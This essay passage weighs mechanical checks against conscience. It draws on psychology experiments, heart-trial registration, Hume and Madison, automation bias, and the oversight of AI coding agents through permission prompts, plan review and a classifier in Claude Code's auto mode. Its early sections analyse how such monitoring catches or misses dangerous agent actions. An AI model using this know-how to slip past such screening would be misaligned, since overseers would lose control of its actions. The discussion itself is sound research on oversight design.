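Users seem to pay more attention when they have something more substantial to judge. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Some of those rejected plans probably come from users who thought of a better idea, so the 39% is not a rate of errors caught. And if nearly all commands are harmless, rejecting 3% of them may be about right. Still, users who reject plans this often must be reading at least some of them.

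A plan is also easier to compare with what the user wants, because a single command may reveal little about the purpose behind it.

Letting the classifier screen commands first would also make dangerous ones less rare among those the user sees. Suppose 10 of an agent's 10,000 actions are dangerous. A user who has to review every action will see a dangerous one about once in 1,000 prompts, and people tend to miss things that rare. A classifier that blocks 89% of dangerous actions and 0.4% of harmless ones would block about 9 dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones. If it sent only those 49 to the user, nearly one in five would be dangerous, and the user would have a much better reason to read them.

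This arrangement lets the user approve harmless actions that the classifier blocked, but not catch dangerous ones that the classifier allowed. When the user wrongly approves a blocked action, the result is worse than if the classifier had decided alone. Anthropic's experiment did not test how well people judge such prompts.

In Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks for it. To send them, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

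Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. This review is likely to take time. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks in which they dealt with the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they didn't.

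## Mechanisms or conscience: the arguments on each side

Anthropic's advice that people review an agent's high-stakes changes themselves relies on their care where an error would cost the most. Railways made the opposite choice when they fitted brakes that a driver can't cancel. The general argument for the railways' choice has five premises:

1. People make serious errors even when they mean well and try to be careful.
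2. They often can't tell when they are making one.
3. Asking them to take more care prevents only some of these errors, because whatever caused the error often weakens their care as well.
4. An outside check can catch many of the rest, because it doesn't depend on the same person's attention or beliefs.
5. The check prevents more harm than it causes.

If all five are true of a job, whoever organises it should rely on the check more than on appeals to conscience and vigilance.

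Hardly anyone disputes that careful people make errors. Whether a check does more good than harm depends on the check. Automatic brakes clearly do more good, because they turned most missed red signals into delays. A check by a second nurse who has already heard the answer may not, because it takes minutes and seems to catch little. Psychologists have tested the more general claims about self-knowledge and effort.

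### Seeing bias in others but not in oneself

Pronin, Lin and Ross, in *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), asked 24 Stanford students how strongly they showed eight biases, such as taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students gave themselves 5.31 on average and the average American 6.75. Stanford students might reasonably expect to reason better than most people, so the researchers asked another class to compare themselves with their classmates. These students gave themselves 5.05 and their classmates 5.85, a smaller gap that was statistically significant for only four of the eight biases. A class can't be less biased than its average member, so at least some of these students misjudged themselves or their classmates.

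In another study, 91 students rated themselves on traits such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than the average student. They then read that 70–80% of people do this. When asked how an objective measure would rate them, only 19 of the 79 said it would be less flattering. The other 60 said their ratings were accurate or too modest. Some of them may have been right. If these students were typical, about half of the 91, or 45, were better than most students, so at least 15 of the 60 denied a bias they had just shown.

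People did not claim to be less prone than their classmates to procrastination, fear of public speaking or overoptimistic planning. Pronin and colleagues suggest that people notice these faults sooner or later, whereas a biased judgement feels like an accurate one. *The Bias Blind Spot*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, lists the result of a 2021 replication as "mixed". People again rated themselves as less biased than others, by one standard deviation. But they also rated themselves as less prone to the visible faults, by about a third of a standard deviation, so ordinary self-flattery probably explains part of the blind spot.

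On average, these students rated themselves just above the scale's midpoint, which meant "somewhat" biased. They could admit to bias in general but still miss it in a judgement they had just made. Similarly, a doctor may know that lost sleep impairs people without noticing how impaired they are themselves. The premise that people can't tell when they are making an error is therefore well supported for biases, wrong beliefs and gradual decline. It is weaker for slips, since even hurried people in an earlier experiment reported about four-fifths of their wrong key presses.

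### Conscience in a hurry

An appeal to conscience assumes that people who are thinking about their duty are more likely to do it. *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (Darley and Batson, 1973) tested this on 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary. Some prepared a short talk on the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller helps an injured stranger after two religious men have passed him by. The others prepared a talk on jobs for seminary graduates.

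An assistant then told some students that they were late, some that the recording room was ready for them, and some that they had a few minutes to spare, and sent each student to another building to record the talk. On the way, the student passed a man slumped in a doorway, who coughed and groaned. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and averages that Darley and Batson published.

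| What the assistant said | Students | Offered some help |
|---|---|---|
| You have a few minutes to spare | 8 | 5 (63%) |
| They are ready for you | 22 | 10 (45%) |
| You are late | 10 | 1 (10%) |

An error in the random assignment put more than half the students in the middle group, which left very few in the other two. If hurry made no difference, a split in helping at least as uneven as 5 of 8 against 1 of 10 would occur about 4% of the time. The experiment is reasonable evidence that hurry reduces helping, but it gives a poor estimate of the size of the effect.

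The experiment is famous mainly for a different result, that preparing to talk about the Good Samaritan made no difference to whether students helped. Of the 19 students assigned the parable, 10 helped, compared with 6 of the 21 assigned the other topic. Darley and Batson found that the difference was not statistically significant and wrote that thinking about the parable "did not increase helping behavior". *Good Samaritans in experiments*, an online critique, objects that failing to detect an effect in 40 people doesn't show that there is none. The data are compatible with anything from a drop in helping of about 6 percentage points to a rise of about 54. *Good Samaritans in experiments* concludes that the parable did increase helping, but this also goes beyond the evidence.

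Conscience may have worked when students had time for it. On a scale of helpfulness from 0 to 5, unhurried students averaged 3.8 if they had prepared the parable and 1.7 if they had not. Among late students, the averages were 1.0 and 0.5. But the unhurried averages come from five and three students respectively, so this is only a possibility.

Later research on hurry is mixed. *Nonzero-Sum Time Perception Is Associated with Greater Willingness to Help* cites past research suggesting that people who are short of time help less. *The effect of time pressure and ego depletion* describes some experiments in which time pressure made adults more cooperative and others in which it made them more selfish. Some of these experiments used economic games, and deciding quickly in a game may differ from being late for an appointment.

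Darley and Batson's interviews suggest two reasons why hurried students walked past the man. Some had seen him but did not realise he might need help until they thought about it later. Reminding them to be kind would not have helped much, because they did not know they had a decision to make. Others seemed anxious afterwards and had apparently decided to keep going because someone was waiting for them, which Darley and Batson put down to "conflict, rather than callousness". An appeal to duty might not have told these students which of their two obligations to meet. A less hurried schedule would have helped both groups.

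### Heart trials before and after registration

Even with plenty of time, an honest person with an interest in the result can judge badly. A trial of a heart drug may measure deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure and many other outcomes. Researchers who choose the main outcome after seeing the results can pick the one that came out well, and may sincerely believe it was the best measure all along. Registration helps prevent this by requiring researchers to name the main outcome publicly beforehand.

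Suppose a drug does nothing. At the usual statistical standard, each outcome has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant benefit by luck. If a trial measures k unrelated outcomes, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.975ᵏ

With ten outcomes, this is about 22%.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) reported a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials in advance and none of the earlier ones.

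Registration and date therefore coincide completely, and anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the drop. Kaplan and Irvin considered several possibilities:

- Later trials might have compared new drugs with effective treatments instead of placebos. But 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones used a placebo.
- Drug companies might have become less involved. But they contributed money or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials.
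- Fewer promising drugs might have been available. But nearly all the trials tested treatments that researchers had already studied.
- Ordinary heart care had improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help. Kaplan and Irvin accept that this could explain some of the drop.
- The institute was directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, while outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. This could also have mattered.

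The best evidence for registration comes from the later trials. Twelve of the 25 found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the main outcome. If researchers had been free to make that measure the main outcome after seeing the results, 12 to 14 of the trials (48% to 56%) could have reported success, close to the earlier rate. The exact number depends on whether the two trials that succeeded on their main outcome are among the 12.

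However, choosing outcomes afterwards probably doesn't explain all the earlier successes. If none of the drugs had worked, each trial would have needed about 33 unrelated outcomes to reach a 57% success rate by luck, so some of the treatments surely did work. Kaplan and Irvin say their study can't show that registration caused the change, but registration is at least a plausible example of an outside check correcting people who were not trying to deceive anyone.

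### Bad motives and honest errors

People may need checking because they want to do wrong or because they might do it without wanting to. Political philosophers have paid more attention to the first reason.

In his essay "Of the Independency of Parliament" (1741), David Hume endorsed a maxim for designing the checks in a constitution: "every man ought to be supposed a knave". He did not think everyone was a knave, and he found it strange that a maxim could be true in politics but false in fact. He argued that people are more honest in private than in groups, because a sense of honour restrains individuals, while members of a party can count on its approval for whatever serves its interests. He added that self-interest needs to sway only the majority of a voting body to determine the result.

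James Madison made a similar argument in *Federalist* 51 (1788), an essay defending the proposed US Constitution. "If men were angels, no government would be necessary," he wrote. Since they are not, each branch of government needs both the power and a personal motive to resist the others. This arrangement can work even if the officials in every branch are ambitious.

In *Federalist* 10, Madison argued that nobody should judge their own case because interest would certainly bias their judgement and might well corrupt their integrity. A biased judge may be entirely honest, so the first reason doesn't depend on bad motives. Similarly, train drivers with perfect motives would still want automatic brakes if they could misread a signal.

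Bad motives and honest mistakes call for different checks. Someone with bad motives will look for a way round a check, so it has to be hard to bypass. Someone who is merely fallible usually wants the check to work, so its designers can explain it openly and allow an override for unusual cases. A hospital that treats its nurses as dishonest may remove the override they need when a barcode is unreadable, while a bank that assumes all its traders are honest may let a thief override its controls.

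The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 asks Claude not to undermine appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development, mainly because current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values. A model with flawed values might do as much harm as one with bad intentions, without knowing that its values are flawed. A model confident of its own good intentions therefore still has a reason to accept oversight, just as a doctor who feels alert has a reason to accept a limit on working hours.

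### Restricting one's own later choices

Many people choose to be checked. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, so he told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore any later order to release him. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) to analyse precommitment, in which people restrict their own later choices because they expect to choose badly. An office worker who asks a colleague to set a firm deadline does the same.

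Precommitment requires people to know their weakness in advance. Pronin's students recognised their own procrastination, so they might well have welcomed a deadline. They were less likely to see a need for protection against biases they believed mainly affected other people. Checks on bias therefore often have to come from someone else. In the United States, a 1997 act of Congress created the public registry of clinical trials, and Kaplan and Irvin report that many major journals later made registration a condition of publication.

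Joseph Heath and Joel Anderson question the contrast between willpower and outside help in "Procrastination and the Extended Will" (2010). They argue that much of what looks like strength of will comes from outside supports such as deadlines, routines and colleagues' expectations. Someone who seems unusually disciplined may have arranged these supports well. On this view, a person who sets up a check in advance is using their will, and the check helps them act on it later.

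Voevodsky turned to proof-checking software because he cared whether his proofs were correct. His example weakens the idea that people have to choose between mechanisms and conscience. But the argument applies best to checks that people choose, or would choose if someone explained them. It gives less support to an employer who imposes a device on staff who have good reasons to object.

### Whether rules crowd out conscience

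A rule can weaken the motive it was meant to support. In "A Fine Is a Price" (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes collected their children late. After four weeks of observation, six of the centres introduced a small fine for parents who were at least ten minutes late. Late collections at those centres roughly doubled. When the centres later dropped the fine, lateness did not return to its old level.

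Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents had felt obliged not to keep the teachers waiting, and that the fine turned the extra time into a service they could buy. Dropping the fine did not restore the obligation. The economist Bruno Frey argued more broadly against Hume's maxim in a 1997 paper, "A Constitution for Knaves Crowds Out Civic Virtues". He argued that citizens may become less willing to behave well without supervision if their government treats them as knaves.

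The day-care result is a serious objection to small penalties, but many outside checks work differently. A parent can choose to be late and pay the fine, but an automatic brake doesn't give a driver the option of paying to pass a red signal. Missed red signals became less common in Britain after the new brakes were introduced, so drivers apparently still cared about them.

The reason people are given for a check may also matter. A nurse may resent a scanner if told that management suspects theft, but has little cause to feel accused if told that everyone misreads labels at the end of a long shift. If so, checks justified by human fallibility should crowd out less goodwill, though the day-care study did not test this.

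### Skills that fade with disuse

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers who automate a job leave the operator with whatever they could not automate. The operator mostly watches the machine, which people struggle to do well for long periods, and takes over when something has gone wrong. The work is hardest then, and the operator has had little recent practice. Bainbridge concluded that operators of automated systems may need more training than before.

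A study of colonoscopies by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) suggests that experienced doctors can become worse at finding growths on their own within months of starting to use an AI tool. Four Polish centres had introduced a program that marks possible growths. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers compared examinations done without the program before and after its introduction. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma (a precancerous growth) fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so differences in patients or workload may explain part of the drop.

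Even if the whole drop is real, the program could still be worth having. In the trial described earlier, a similar program raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma by 14.4 percentage points. If using the program costs doctors 6 points whenever they work without it, patients as a group come out ahead as long as it is unavailable in a share q of examinations for which

14.4 × (1 − q) > 6 × q

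This is true when q is below about 71%. The two figures come from different hospitals, so that threshold is only a rough guide. It also assumes that the program keeps working as well as it did in the trial. If the program gets worse without anyone noticing, doctors will need their own skill while it is still on.

Bainbridge suggested having operators control the process by hand for a short part of each shift, or practise on a simulator if that isn't possible. Hospitals could likewise schedule some examinations without the program and track how many growths each doctor finds. That would preserve doctors' skill and reveal any decline, but some patients would get a less thorough examination so that later patients could have a more skilled doctor.

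Skill matters less where nobody needs to take over from the tool. Few people would give up spelling checkers to keep writers in practice. The objection is strongest for jobs such as flying, where the automation can fail suddenly and a person has to continue the work.

### Responsibility and judgement

Some philosophers object to automation bias even when it causes no harm. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish a weak form, in which people follow a machine without looking at the evidence against it, from a strong form, in which they see that evidence and follow the machine anyway. They regard the weak form as negligence and argue that the strong form compromises people's autonomy and their duty to use their own judgement when the stakes are high.

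Jovchevski and colleagues describe a radiologist looking at a spot on a patient's lung. There are two warning signs: the spot has irregular edges, and the patient has smoked heavily. A program classifies the spot as benign, and the radiologist discharges the patient because the program is usually right. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that the program's reliability isn't enough on its own to justify the decision. The radiologist has a duty to decide based on the facts of the patient's case, and their role was to treat the program's answer as open to question. Jovchevski and colleagues think such an error is morally more troubling than the same error by a machine with full authority to decide.

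People sometimes defer to AI advice over their own judgment. Jovchevski and colleagues describe an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which participants judged whether another player would cooperate with them in a game. Among those who thought the player very unlikely to cooperate, 6% still chose to cooperate when they had no advice, and 44% did when they received advice to cooperate that they believed came from an AI system. The same advice from a supposed human expert had no significant effect.

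But a program's record is also evidence about the patient. If it makes fewer errors than the radiologist on spots like this one, following it gives this patient a better chance of the right diagnosis. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational, particularly when a system reliably does much better than people at a task they can't verify. Their argument is more convincing when the person knows something that the program doesn't take into account. In another of their examples, a loan officer knows that an AI system was trained on data that included too few people with irregular incomes, yet accepts its high-risk rating for such a person.

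The objection also applies mainly to machines that give advice. An automatic brake rarely overrides a train driver's considered judgement, because hardly any driver has decided to pass a red signal. A scanner that stops a nurse from giving the wrong drug doesn't seem to wrong the patient. The case for human judgement is much stronger when someone sentences a defendant or orders a lethal attack, because the person affected can reasonably demand that somebody weigh the reasons.

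For decisions without severe time pressure, Jovchevski and colleagues propose programs that prompt users to reflect on their decisions, and signals that warn when a particular output may be unreliable. Unlike a general warning, such a signal would show people which answers to doubt, but the system's designers would first need a way to identify those answers.

### Who checks the checker

If fallible people need checks, so do the people who build and operate those checks, and so do the people who check them. In practice, this series can stop early because each further check of the same kind catches fewer errors.

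Suppose a job produces 1,000 errors and each check of a certain kind misses 20% of them. All such checks miss the same 50 errors, but they miss the others independently. One check lets 200 errors through, two let about 74 through, three about 54 and four about 51. The fourth check catches only about three more errors, so it is hardly worth adding. Catching the last 50 requires a different kind of check, such as a test of the finished product.

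A checker can also be much easier to check than the work it checks. A person can read the definitions behind a huge computer-checked proof but not the proof itself. An engineer can test a train's automatic brake by running the train at a red signal on a closed track. When people can't inspect a checker directly, they can plant known errors and count how many it catches, as airports do with false images of weapons.

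Checkers can also check one another, as Madison proposed, which removes the need for a final authority that nobody checks. Trial registration works similarly, because anyone can compare a published paper with the public record, including a rival with a motive to find discrepancies. But the record protects patients only if someone reads it.

### Who controls the mechanism

In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster changed his mind about constitutions as a form of precommitment, arguing that they often serve to bind other people rather than the people who write them. Similarly, a manager who installs a workplace monitoring system "because everyone makes mistakes" may not be subject to it, and also decides what counts as a mistake.

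A mechanism can have this power even if staff are formally free to ignore it. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers about programs that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Many did not consider the programs particularly reliable, but preferred to use them because this reduced the personal and professional risk of their decisions. Jovchevski and colleagues also describe how American doctors risk being labelled "overprescribers", damaging their reputations and even losing their licences if they prescribe differently from what a program called NarxCare recommends.

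These people followed the program without necessarily trusting it, so they were not showing automation bias. They had good reasons to protect themselves. More training in critical thinking would not remove those reasons, and neither would a legal duty such as Article 14's requirement that overseers be able to disregard a system's output.

A person who has to carry out an order can refuse it, which is an advantage of conscience missing from the argument for mechanisms. An organisation that replaces that person with a device removes a possible source of error, but also someone who might have objected. The more a mechanism can do without anyone's agreement, the more its effects depend on the intentions of whoever controls it.

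The danger is smaller when the mechanism is narrow. An automatic brake that acts only at red signals gives a railway little power over its drivers, while a program that scores people's conduct gives its owner a great deal. Madison's remedy also applies. The people who set the rules should not be the only ones who can inspect the results, change the rules or hear appeals.

Organisations can also make it easier for staff to disagree with an automated system. Many require an explanation only when staff override the system, which encourages them to go along with it. They could instead ask staff to explain a random sample of all decisions, including those where they agreed with the system.
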